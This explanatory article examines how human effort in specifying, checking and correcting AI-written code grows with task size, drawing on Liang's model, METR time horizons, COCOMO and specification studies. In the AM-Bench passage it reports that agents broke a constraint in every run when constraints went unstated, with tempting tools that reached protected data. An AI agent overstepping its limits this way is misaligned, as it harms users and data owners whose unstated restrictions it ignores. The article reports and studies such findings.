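# Human effort in specifying, checking and correcting AI-written code, and how it scales with task size

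## What it means for human effort to grow with task size

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. It combines a language model with a program that gives the model tools, such as a command line and access to files. People still decide what the software should do, check what the agent produces and fix what it gets wrong. As agents improve, how much more software the same number of people can produce depends partly on how fast the time they spend on this work grows with task size.

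Suppose a shop wants its customers to be able to download their invoices. A developer describes the feature to the agent in a few sentences or a few pages. The agent reads the existing code, writes the new parts and runs the tests, which are small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. If a test fails, the agent can try again without anyone's help. When it has finished, it submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that must be approved before joining the main code. In a step called code review, another developer reads the changes, perhaps asks for alterations, and accepts or rejects them. Teams reviewed their own members' code this way long before agents existed. Passing tests are rarely enough for the reviewer to accept the changes, because tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

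Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, divides the human effort in such work into four parts:

H = H_spec + H_decompose + H_verify + H_correct

Specification is telling the agent what is wanted, such as which invoices to show, in what format, and to whom. Decomposition is breaking the job into pieces that an agent can handle. Verification is checking whether the result is right, by reading it, testing it or proving it correct. Correction is repairing or redoing what the agent got wrong. Time the agent spends running unattended does not count towards H.

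Liang reports that people who work with agents keep finding that "twice the task still means roughly twice the human effort." Agents make them faster, but the time they spend on instructions, checks and repairs stays proportional to the size of the task. To explain this observation, Liang builds a formal model in which it holds whenever a human must supply a fixed share of a task's decisions. The opposing expectation is that human effort becomes a vanishing share of the total. On this view, an agent ten times as capable should need less than a tenth of the supervision. Forecasts in which millions of agents compress a decade of research into a year seem to depend on a similar assumption.

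### Coefficient and exponent

Task size (E) is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do the work without AI. The effort ratio, H/E, is human effort (H) divided by task size, so a ratio of 0.1 means six minutes of human effort for each hour the task would take without AI. If H = c × E^a, then c is the coefficient and a is the scaling exponent. The practitioners' claim corresponds to an exponent of 1, where doubling the task size doubles the effort. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the task size raises effort by about 41%, and with an exponent of 0, effort stays the same regardless of task size.

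Three hypothetical teams show how the two numbers can differ. The first spends a tenth of the task's size on supervision. The second spends the same, plus a fixed half hour per task to brief the agent and set up its access. The third team's effort grows with the square root of task size.

| Human effort in hours | 1-hour task | 10-hour task | 100-hour task | Apparent exponent, 1 to 10 hours | Apparent exponent, 10 to 100 hours |
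|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1E | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 + 0.1E | 0.6 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 × √E | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The apparent exponent comes from comparing two task sizes. When the task grows from one hour to ten, the second team's effort rises from 0.6 to 1.5 hours, so its apparent exponent is log(1.5/0.6) / log(10), or 0.40. Anyone who had data only on tasks in this range would conclude that this team's effort grows more slowly than the third team's. But the second team's effort eventually grows in proportion to task size, and on a 1,000-hour task it would spend 100.5 hours, compared with about 19 for the third team. With data only from short tasks, people can therefore mistake a fixed amount of effort spread over more work for a share of human effort that keeps falling. The second team's effort ratio drops from 0.6 to 0.15 and then levels off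 just above 0.1, which limits its speedup, while only the third team's ratio keeps falling towards zero.

The expectation about an agent ten times as capable confuses the coefficient with the exponent. If a better agent needs a tenth of the supervision on the same task, the coefficient has fallen, but this doesn't show how effort grows with task size. Real data makes the two easy to confuse because people give larger tasks to better agents. Suppose one year's agent needs 0.1 hours of attention per hour of work and its users give it ten-hour tasks, while the next year's agent needs 0.01 hours and gets hundred-hour tasks. Human effort is one hour in both years. Plotted together, the two points give an exponent of zero, although effort is proportional to task size for each agent. Measuring the exponent requires keeping the agent fixed and varying the task size.

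METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that instead held the task fixed and varied the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked all participants to make a model-training script run faster and randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. Each person had eight hours of active human time. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. Active human hours are the right measure of human effort, though they may also include work that participants did by hand. Because the pilot used only one task, it can detect a change in the coefficient but provides no information about the exponent.

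### Hours, lines and decisions

All of this depends on what counts as size, and the candidates do not grow in step with one another.

Human hours apply to any kind of work and convert directly into wages, but they depend on who does the work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues in METR's own code. If a maintainer finishes a job in one hour, half an hour of supervision gives an effort ratio of 0.5 against the maintainer's time, but between 0.03 and 0.1 against the contractors'. If contractors took the same multiple of maintainers' time on tasks of every size, the choice of group would change only the coefficient. But Kwa and colleagues suspect that on one widely used set of coding problems, estimates based on maintainers' time fall short of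 contractors' time especially on the easier problems. A gap that narrows as tasks grow would also change the measured exponent.

The hours a task takes a person are also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises as the time people need goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. If tasks that are harder for the agent need more correction, as is plausible, human effort could look almost flat across that range and rise noticeably only beyond it. That would be a second reason to distrust exponents fitted to short tasks.

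Task size also depends on what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts only coherent pieces of work that can't be trivially split up. By that definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. This affects how to interpret reports of months of labour done with a few hours of human attention. If the labour was a thousand near-identical conversions, one instruction may have covered them all. A single system of the same size with many interdependent parts would be stronger evidence that attention need not grow as fast as the task.

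Lines of code are easy to count, and they are what a reviewer has to read. They are a poor measure of work, since an agent can solve the same problem in 200 lines or in 2,000. Even without AI, effort and lines do not rise in strict proportion. The classic cost model is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after fitting it to 63 projects. Its basic form is

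person-months = c × (thousands of lines)^b

with b at 1.05 for small teams on familiar ground, 1.12 for intermediate projects and 1.20 for software under tight constraints, such as flight control. The coefficient c runs from 2.4 to 3.6. Doubling the code thus multiplies the labour by between 2.07 and 2.30. For the easiest class of project, 10,000 lines take about 27 person-months and 100,000 lines about 302. The usual explanation is that larger systems need more coordination between people and more work to fit the parts together. COCOMO II, the revision from 2000, lets the exponent range from 0.91 to about 1.23 depending on features of the project such as how familiar the product is and how well the team works together, so some projects can even show economies of scale.

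Suppose human effort on AI-written code is exactly proportional to lines of code. If the hours a task would take without AI grow as lines to the power 1.05 to 1.20, the range of Boehm's exponents, then human effort would grow as those hours to the power 0.83 to 0.95. From identical data, one researcher measuring task size in lines could report proportional growth, while another measuring it in hours could report slower than proportional growth. The conversion is rough because Boehm's exponents describe code that people wrote, and agents may pad theirs differently.

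Liang measures size in decisions, treating a task as a sequence of choices whose right answers depend on what the human wants. The agent can guess only some of those answers. Of the three measures, this one is closest to what specification consists of. Renaming a function throughout a large codebase may touch thousands of lines but involve one decision, while a twenty-line change to the rules for refunding customers may involve a dozen. But decisions are hard to count in a real project, so testing the claim means using hours or lines instead. If larger projects contain a bigger share of routine code, effort proportional to decisions will again seem to grow less than proportionally when size is measured in hours or lines.

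### The time horizon

Human hours are the unit of the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. An AI system's time horizon is the task size at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues introduced it with a set of 170 tasks, most of which skilled professionals had also attempted against the clock. One of the short ones was to pick the shell script out of four file names, which took people three seconds. One that took 56 minutes was to write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples, and an eight-hour one was to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted, for each agent, the curve

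p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time people needed, p is the agent's chance of success, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks lengthen, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The chance is therefore 50% when t equals h, and h is the time horizon. It describes the size of a task and not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

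GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. METR's latest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, which gives results on an enlarged set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months for the period from 2019 to early 2025.

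The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon value. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January were eight hours or longer, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. The November set includes much longer tasks, but their human times are mostly estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of one 40-hour week could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

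Even when an agent has a horizon of a week, a week's work still takes human attention. For the tasks with automatic scoring, METR's staff specified the work in advance by writing self-contained instructions with clear criteria for success, and a program checks the results. Two of the four parts of human effort are therefore largely taken care of before the agent starts. With a 50% chance of success, a person also has to find out whether a given result is correct. In the data of Kwa and colleagues, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%.

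Performance falls without those conditions. In one of the November tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's own research, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons at 80% success with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. The estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's figure of about 16 minutes and 41 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. These ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR estimates from the models' scores on a general index of capability and the companies' tasks were of a different kind. They still indicate a wide gap between the work an agent can finish once someone has fully specified it and automated the checking,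 and the work users give it.

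## The argument that human effort must stay proportional

Somebody has to write that full specification, and Liang argues that this work can't fall below a fixed share of the task as long as part of the task is new to the agent. A competent programmer could build the invoice page in several ways, and the shop may care whether refunded orders appear on it, or whether a customer's accountant can log in too. In Liang's formulas, E is measured in such decisions, not hours. A decision is novel if the agent can't infer it from its training or the existing code. The novelty fraction, ν (nu), is the share of decisions that are novel, so at ν = 0.1 a person has to supply one decision in ten.

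### Four terms and five assumptions

Each part of human effort includes a term proportional to E. In specification, the person supplies the novel decisions, which takes νE units of effort if each decision takes one unit. Liang holds that a meaningful check must cover at least some fixed fraction of the output. Since output grows with the number of decisions, verification adds c_v × E, where c_v is smaller for an agent that people trust more.

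The correction term comes from a picture of the agent drifting off course. Every step adds a small random error of typical size σ. Some errors cancel out, so the drift after k steps grows only with the square root of k, and a person who wants to keep it within a tolerance δ has to step in about every δ²/σ² steps. If the tolerance is ten times the typical error, that means every 100 steps. A task twice as long needs twice as many interventions, so correction adds c_c × E. Liang derives nothing comparable for decomposition and simply enters it as c_d × E. The sum is

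H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

which is proportional to E because each of its parts is. Liang calls this step "essentially bookkeeping" and sets out the five assumptions behind it, with what would follow if each failed.

| Assumption | What follows if it fails, according to Liang |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One instruction settles many smaller decisions, and specification may grow somewhat more slowly than the task |
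| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | Effort stays proportional as long as every decision has some chance of needing a person |
| Checking means inspecting a share of the output | Tests or proofs could make the effort of checking constant |
| The person knows beforehand what they want | If wishes emerge during the work, the person has to stay involved throughout; an agent with goals of its own would need no instructions |
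| The agent does not learn during the task | Specification could grow as slowly as the logarithm of task size |

Liang draws a bolder conclusion from the same sum. If even one of the four constants is positive, effort is proportional to task size, so it can grow more slowly only if all four are zero. Effort therefore jumps from proportional to constant as agents improve, without an intermediate stage where it grows with, say, the square root of task size. Liang says the assumptions don't already contain this consequence, but also calls it "the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong."

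The prediction follows from the model's form almost as directly as the straight line does. Every term is a constant times E, so total effort must be either proportional to E or zero. The change from proportional effort to zero is also less abrupt for tasks of realistic size. In a task of 200 decisions, the chance that no decision is novel is 13% when the novelty fraction is 1%, 82% when it is 0.1%, and 98% when it is 0.01%. As an agent improved in this way, its user would see a steadily growing share of tasks that need no specification beyond the initial request, even though effort stayed proportional to E on average.

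### What the simulations add

Liang also ran the model as a computer simulation. The program randomly marks some decisions as novel, and the person spends one unit of effort specifying each of those. The agent then succeeds or fails with a set probability, and in one configuration it catches most of its own errors. Each remaining error requires two units of effort from the person. Liang tried four configurations on tasks of nine sizes, from 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs each, and fitted exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. This nearly proportional growth was almost inevitable, because each kind of human effort in the program averages a fixed amount per decision.

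A line of arithmetic gives the same results. In the medium-novelty configuration, 30% of decisions are novel. The agent gets 70% of those wrong, along with 5% of the routine ones, and checking costs 0.05 units per decision:

H/E = 0.3 + 0.05 + 2 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.84

The high-capability agent faces the same share of novel decisions but fails on only 30% of them and on 1% of the routine ones. It catches four errors in five by itself, and checking its work costs 0.02 units per decision:

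H/E = 0.3 + 0.02 + 2 × 0.2 × (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.01) = 0.36

| Configuration | Specification | Verification | Correction | H/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty (ν = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Medium novelty (ν = 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| High novelty (ν = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| High capability (ν = 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

Between the medium-novelty and high-capability cases, correction falls by more than nine tenths, but the total falls only from 0.84 to 0.36. Of that 0.36, 0.3 is the novelty fraction, ν, which Liang held fixed while everything else about the agent improved. But the model defines novelty by what the agent can't infer, so a better agent ought to lower it. If ν fell to 0.1 and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 0.14. Another of Liang's simulations varies how much of the person's intent the agent can infer, and the ratio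 drops from 1.05 when the agent infers nothing to 0.06 when it infers 99%. The exponent is still 1, but the ratio falls by a factor of more than 17, compared with 2.3 when ν was held fixed.

The ratios count units of specification effort per decision rather than hours. The two would match only if describing a decision took as long as carrying it out by hand, so the 1.99 for high novelty doesn't by itself mean that working with the agent takes twice as long as working alone. The program also makes instructions oddly ineffective. In the first three configurations, the person spends effort specifying every novel decision, and the agent still gets 70% of them wrong. If a specified decision were as easy for the agent as a routine one, the medium-novelty ratio would be 0.45.

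### Amdahl's law and problems that grow

Liang describes the model as structurally identical to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers with many processors. If a share s of a program has to run in sequence, N processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

which never exceeds 1/s. With agents in place of processors and novel decisions in place of the sequential part, a task with ν = 0.1 goes at most ten times faster, however many agents work on it. Liang applies this to the forecast that AI could compress a century of biology into five to ten years. If a tenth of scientific labour is insight that has to happen in sequence, the limit is about tenfold, and the century takes about a decade.

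Amdahl (1967) observed that for about ten years, the housekeeping work of managing data had taken up close to 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and that this work appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. No such record exists for the novelty fraction, so the analogy gives the form of the limit but not its value.

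It also leaves the exponent open, because Amdahl's law describes a problem of fixed size. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reports on three physics programs with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula gives them speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by making the problems larger along with the machine. Loading the program and other sequential steps took about as long as before while the parallel part grew, so the sequential share shrank.

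Human effort behaves like this if the number of novel decisions stays fixed as the task grows, as loading time does. The number stays fixed when the same few choices cover every file, but it grows when a project consists of unrelated features. Liang discusses Gustafson's result but interprets it as agents solving more routine problems in the same time. That interpretation doesn't cover a single large project whose routine part grows faster than its novel part, which is the case that would bring the exponent below 1.

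### Instructions that settle many decisions at once

Independence is the easiest of the five assumptions to doubt, since a good instruction normally settles many details. "Follow the layout of the orders page" might settle thirty. Liang replies that a hierarchy of instructions reduces specification by a constant factor, possibly a large one, and that specification still grows at least as fast as E^(1−ε), for some unspecified ε. These claims differ, because a constant factor leaves the exponent at 1, while the formula allows an exponent below 1, which the model rules out.

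How slowly human effort could grow with task size depends on how detailed a person's wishes are. Suppose every decision opens up ten smaller ones, so that a task with 10,000 decisions at the bottom has four levels and a task with a million has six. Someone who cares about every level must put in effort proportional to the size of the task. Someone who cares only about the top two levels makes 110 decisions in both cases, which gives an exponent of 0. Someone who always settles the upper half of the levels makes 110 decisions for the smaller task and 1,110 for the one a hundred times larger, which gives an exponent of about 0.5.

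Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest to measuring who decides what. It covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This is consistent with people settling the higher-level decisions and leaving most of the lower-level ones to the agent.

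It isn't enough to break proportionality, though. At those shares, a person would make 15 of 50 decisions, or 30%, in a task with 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions. If the task grew only in its details, to 10 and 400, the person would make 87 of 410, or 21%. The person's share can't go below 20% unless people also give up a larger part of the execution decisions as tasks grow, and averages over sessions of every size don't show whether they do. The agent could also have guessed some of the decisions that users made, because people sometimes decide things out of habit or because they happened to think of them first.

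The Anthropic data also suggests that the amount of specification depends on who writes it. A prompt from a novice in the subject typically led to about five actions by the agent, and a prompt from an expert to about twelve. Part of this gap reflects differences in their work. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and other factors, each step up a five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions per prompt, or about 40% more from bottom to top. Liang's ν depends only on the task and the agent, so it doesn't account for differences in how much people can convey in one sentence.

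### Learning during a task, and trust between tasks

An agent that learned as it worked would need instruction less and less often. If the chance that a decision is novel fell as 1/t, where t is the decision's place in the sequence, a person would supply about 5 decisions in a task of 100 and about 10 in a task of 10,000. If it fell as 1/√t, the person would supply about 19 and 199, and the exponent would again be close to one half. Liang considers learning the most likely way for the framework to fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no current system learned like this. Agents add new information to their context (the text they can consult while working) but don't update their weights (the numbers set during training).

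Updating the weights may not be necessary. Once somebody has told an agent to store all amounts in cents, it can look up that instruction for the rest of the job. How much this helps depends on how closely later decisions resemble earlier ones. In a long project with many similar parts, the first few answers could cover most later decisions, and novelty would decline even though the agent had learned nothing in Liang's sense. However, this would reduce only the specification effort, and the verification term would still grow with the output.

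For that term, Liang allows that c_v could approach zero for an agent that people trust completely, but adds that learning how far to trust it takes experience proportional to E. However, people can carry this experience over from earlier tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual. This suggests that people replace constant approval with selective attention. But approving actions is only one part of verification, and someone who lets the agent run freely may still read all the code at the end.

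People also choose how thoroughly to check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system and decides how much effort to put into verification, with each further bit of effort catching fewer additional errors. If effort is a choice, people need not inspect the same share of a large change as of a small one. For repetitive work, a fixed-size sample may be enough. A reviewer who finds no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen file conversions can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the conversions are wrong, whether there are 3,000 files or 300,000. Sampling is much less useful when one wrong line anywhere could expose customers' data, because the reviewer has to find that line, not just estimate the error rate.

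Automatic checks could remove the reading altogether, and here Liang's text and formulas disagree. The text argues that knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell anyone what the right answer is, so specification still costs νE even when a program can check everything. The formula behind one of the paper's charts is

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8v) + 0.05(1 − v) + 0.02

where v is the degree to which a program can check the result. With ν at 0.3, full checkability brings the ratio down from 0.37 to 0.08, well below the 0.3 that specification alone should cost. The formula makes sense if the agent can try out answers until one passes. But then somebody has to write the check, and a check that can tell the right refund rule from a wrong one already contains the rule. In *Djinnlang* (2026), a programming language built around this division of labour, the programmer writes only specifications and a language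 model supplies the code with a proof that it meets them. Nobody needs to read the code, but people still write the specifications.

Liang's paper seems to have drawn no direct published reply. The closest thing is a separate model that Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, set out a month later without citing it. Loosmore divides the human work that an agent displaces by the human time spent on planning, interruptions and review, which gives roughly the inverse of the effort ratio. As the agent accumulates a memory of earlier work, interruptions and review shrink towards zero in this model, whereas Liang keeps the checking term for any agent short of perfect trust. Planning can't vanish in either. It has a floor, the time it takes to convey whatever is new about the task, and this sets a ceiling on what one hour of attention can achieve:

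maximum leverage = displaced work × speed of human input / novel information

The ceiling stays the same for large and small tasks if novel information grows in proportion to displaced work. If a task ten times as large contains only twice as much novel information, the ceiling is five times higher. Loosmore does not say how the two grow together, and lists measuring novel information as an open problem.

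Loosmore also divides planning effort across repeated runs of a task. A task that runs a hundred times after one round of planning needs a hundredth of that planning effort per run, plus upkeep when its surroundings change. Liang accepts that similar tasks share structure but says that this moves the boundary of what is novel without changing the scaling law. But if a hundred related conversions count as one large task, the same savings lower the exponent.

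### How often someone has to check

Liang offers a second reason for correction to stay proportional, based on how errors compound. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of E steps succeeds with probability p^E. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task comes out right only 36.6% of the time. The person therefore checks every k steps, where

k = log R / log p

rounded down, and R is the lowest acceptable chance that a stretch of k steps contains no error. Liang sets R at 0.8.

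| Reliability per step | Steps between checks | Checks in a 1,000-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 250 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 4 |

For a given agent, the number of checks is proportional to the length of the task, as Liang says. But the paper also states that checkpoint frequency falls "only logarithmically with capability", and the formula contradicts this if capability means reliability. When p is close to 1, the interval between checks, k, is approximately 0.22/(1 − p), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the interval about ten times longer. The contradiction is worse if, as Liang assumes, every additional nine of reliability takes about the same engineering effort, because each equal step of effort would then cut the number of checks by a factor of ten. This doesn't change the exponent of 1, but it contradicts the suggestion that better agents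 reduce checking only slowly.

The drift model, too, understates how much human effort a better agent could save, because it assumes the agent can't notice its own errors. Suppose an agent uses test results to remove a tenth of its accumulated drift at every step. If the tolerance is ten times the typical error per step, the drift would exceed it less than once in 70,000 steps, compared with about once in 100 without correction. Human effort would still grow in proportion to the task, but with a coefficient hundreds of times smaller.

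Checking less often doesn't necessarily save effort. If each check covers everything since the last one, the person reads all 1,000 steps whether they stop 45 times or four. Effort falls only if people can judge a long stretch of work almost as quickly as a short one, for instance from a summary or test results. R is also the reliability of each stretch, not of the whole task, although the paper describes it as end-to-end reliability. If each of 45 stretches has an 80% chance of being error-free, about nine will contain an error, and the finished task is right only if the person finds and fixes all of them. Real agents also don't fail at a constant rate. A constant rate would make the time horizon at 80% success about three times shorter than the one at 50%, but in the data of Kwa and colleagues it was four to six times shorter.

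### What would count as evidence

Liang describes the evidence as consistent with the model, not as proof of it. The evidence includes a METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, Google's survey of software professionals, and telemetry from firms whose developers wrote more code without delivering software faster. All three compare more AI use with less or none. This can give the ratio of human time with AI to human time without it, averaged over the tasks people happened to do. Estimating the exponent that relates human time to task size requires measuring human time on small and large tasks with the same agent.

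Liang cites one comparison that varies the tasks. Agents resolved 65% to 75% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of mostly short repairs, but only 19% to 21% of the tasks in SWE-EVO, which involve changes to many files. These rates measure success without human help, and the harder tasks differ in both size and novelty. Liang also says that the human effort needed to write the paper with Claude grew in proportion to the paper's complexity, but this is an anecdote about one task.

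The novelty explanation is also hard to disprove. Liang attributes the slowdown in METR's trial to a high novelty fraction, but nobody measured that fraction separately, so a low fraction would have explained a speedup equally well. Testing the model would require estimating the novelty of a set of tasks before the work began, for instance by having an agent predict the user's choices, and then checking whether human effort varied with those estimates.

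Liang is more specific about what would falsify the thesis. Liang limits it to agents that don't learn during a task, goals that come from people, and results that need human judgement. Within those limits, it fails if novelty declines during a single task as t^(−α), for any α above zero. It could also fail if agents learned to explore and verify new results on their own, which Liang finds plausible in mathematics and parts of engineering. Or it could fail if AI gave people new ways of thinking that suddenly turned novel work into routine work.

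Liang also accepts that some goals already need only constant effort, such as an instruction to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. Both the instruction and the check are short, however much work lies between them. Liang replies that most people would turn out to have further wishes, such as that the app be clearly legal and not collapse after six months, and that the number of these wishes grows with the complexity of the work. The first point is convincing, but the second repeats the claim of proportional growth, applied to wishes that people discover along the way.

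Records of real sessions give the reply some support. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorts users of coding agents by how they behave, and the most common type keeps a stable goal while correcting the agent's output in detail. Even in "vibe coding", where people leave the writing of code to the agent, such users accounted for 36.7% of sessions, while those who changed their goal midway accounted for only 4.6%. So people mostly know what they want but still make many corrections once they see the result. Some of these corrections add preferences that people recognized late, and others fix plain mistakes. Better agents should make fewer mistakes but might do little to reduce the corrections that come from late preferences.

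Estimates from everyday use also leave out the tasks that developers never give to an agent. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves, that is, when they expect an effort ratio above 1. If developers keep more of the large, unfamiliar tasks for themselves, effort will appear to grow more slowly with task size in the delegated tasks than it would across all their work.

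Replaying the same tasks with different agents avoids that problem. *SWE-Together* (2026) does this with recorded sessions, using a simulated user who follows the original user's requests and steps in when the agent goes wrong. It tests whether stronger models need less intervention, counting explicit corrections in full and gentler nudges at a lower weight. This comparison concerns the coefficient, and it counts interventions rather than measuring human time. Grouping the same sessions by task size, separately for each agent, would give a first estimate of the exponent for correction.

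## Specifying the work and dividing it into parts

A specification narrows the possible programs to ones that a person would accept. *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, a newsletter essay on software, gives the example of someone who asks for a tool that converts miles to kilometres. A phone app, a command-line script or a web page would all fit the request, and the conversion factor could be 1.6 or 1.609. Asking for a text box on a website rules out many of these options, and every further detail rules out more. The person can stop adding detail once they would be satisfied with any reasonable program that fits the description. How soon that happens depends more on how particular the person is and how well the agent chooses among the remaining options than on how much code the job takes.

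A specification can be much shorter than the program it describes. In *Djinnlang*, the specification for sorting a list has two conditions: the output contains the same items as the input, and they are in order. Those conditions fit a ten-line program as well as a thousand-line one tuned for speed. A payroll program needs a specification closer to its own length, because many of its lines carry a rule that nobody could guess. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which tests whether language models can write code along with a proof that it meets a formal specification, found that specification length predicted difficulty less well than solution length did.

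### What a specification has to contain

People can leave out of a specification whatever the agent would get right anyway. For the invoice page, nobody has to explain that customers should see only their own invoices, and the existing code shows how the shop writes dates. A rule against logging customers' addresses can go in a standing instruction file, which the agent reads at the start of every task. Choosing a payment provider settles both the error codes and the refund procedure. *Spec-Driven Code Evolution*, from CodeSpeak, a company whose tool generates code from plain-English descriptions, starts from the premise that much code consists of details that are obvious to people and that machines no longer need spelled out.

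Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested which details are worth writing in a specification. In their study, 72 people who had taken courses in requirements each used ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, to solve one of two small Python tasks, such as finding free meeting slots in a calendar. A third started prompting without filling in a template. Another third first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest used a longer template that also asked for invariants (conditions that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid answers. On average, the three groups' programs failed 21.5, 19.7 and 11.4 of the 33 hidden tests, respectively.

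So the short template barely helped, while the long one roughly halved the failures, but only one of the 24 people who used the long template passed every test. The groups differed clearly in the simple comparison, but the adjusted estimate for the long template was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also included rules that the researchers considered plausible for such a program, so a participant could specify a different, equally sensible rule and still fail.

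Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and wrote six weaker versions of each. Each weaker version omitted one kind of information or made it ambiguous: the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). Five models, each in four agent programs, attempted every version three times.

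| Version of the task | Finished | Finished without breaking a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When the goal or context was unclear, most runs ended without a finished task, which a user would notice. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with full information but broke a constraint every time. The tasks contain tempting tools that reach protected data, so omitting a prohibition probably does more harm here than in everyday work.

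Agents could spare people from having to find gaps in a specification by asking about them, but they seldom asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would raise the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing. People therefore have to think of constraints unprompted. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They found that mismatches between what developers wanted and what agents did became less common over time, but broken constraints made up a growing share of those mismatches.

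Questions work better for facts that only the client knows. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and had a language model play the client. GPT-5.6 Luna passed all acceptance tests on 6% of the tasks with only the initial request, 49% after asking the client questions, and 75% with the complete requirements. The 6% may exaggerate how much clients have to spell out, because the tests require particular input and output formats that a real client might leave to the developer. Each task has only three to seven separately tested requirements, too narrow a range to show whether larger commissions need more answers. Answering also takes time, and *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 underspecified coding tasks, points out that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result.

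The completeness of a description matters much more than its length. In an experiment in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent succeeded with a compact description but failed with a long-winded one that lacked some exact names the task required. Once the researchers added those names to the long version, the agent passed despite the filler.

### Whether a complete specification is as long as the program

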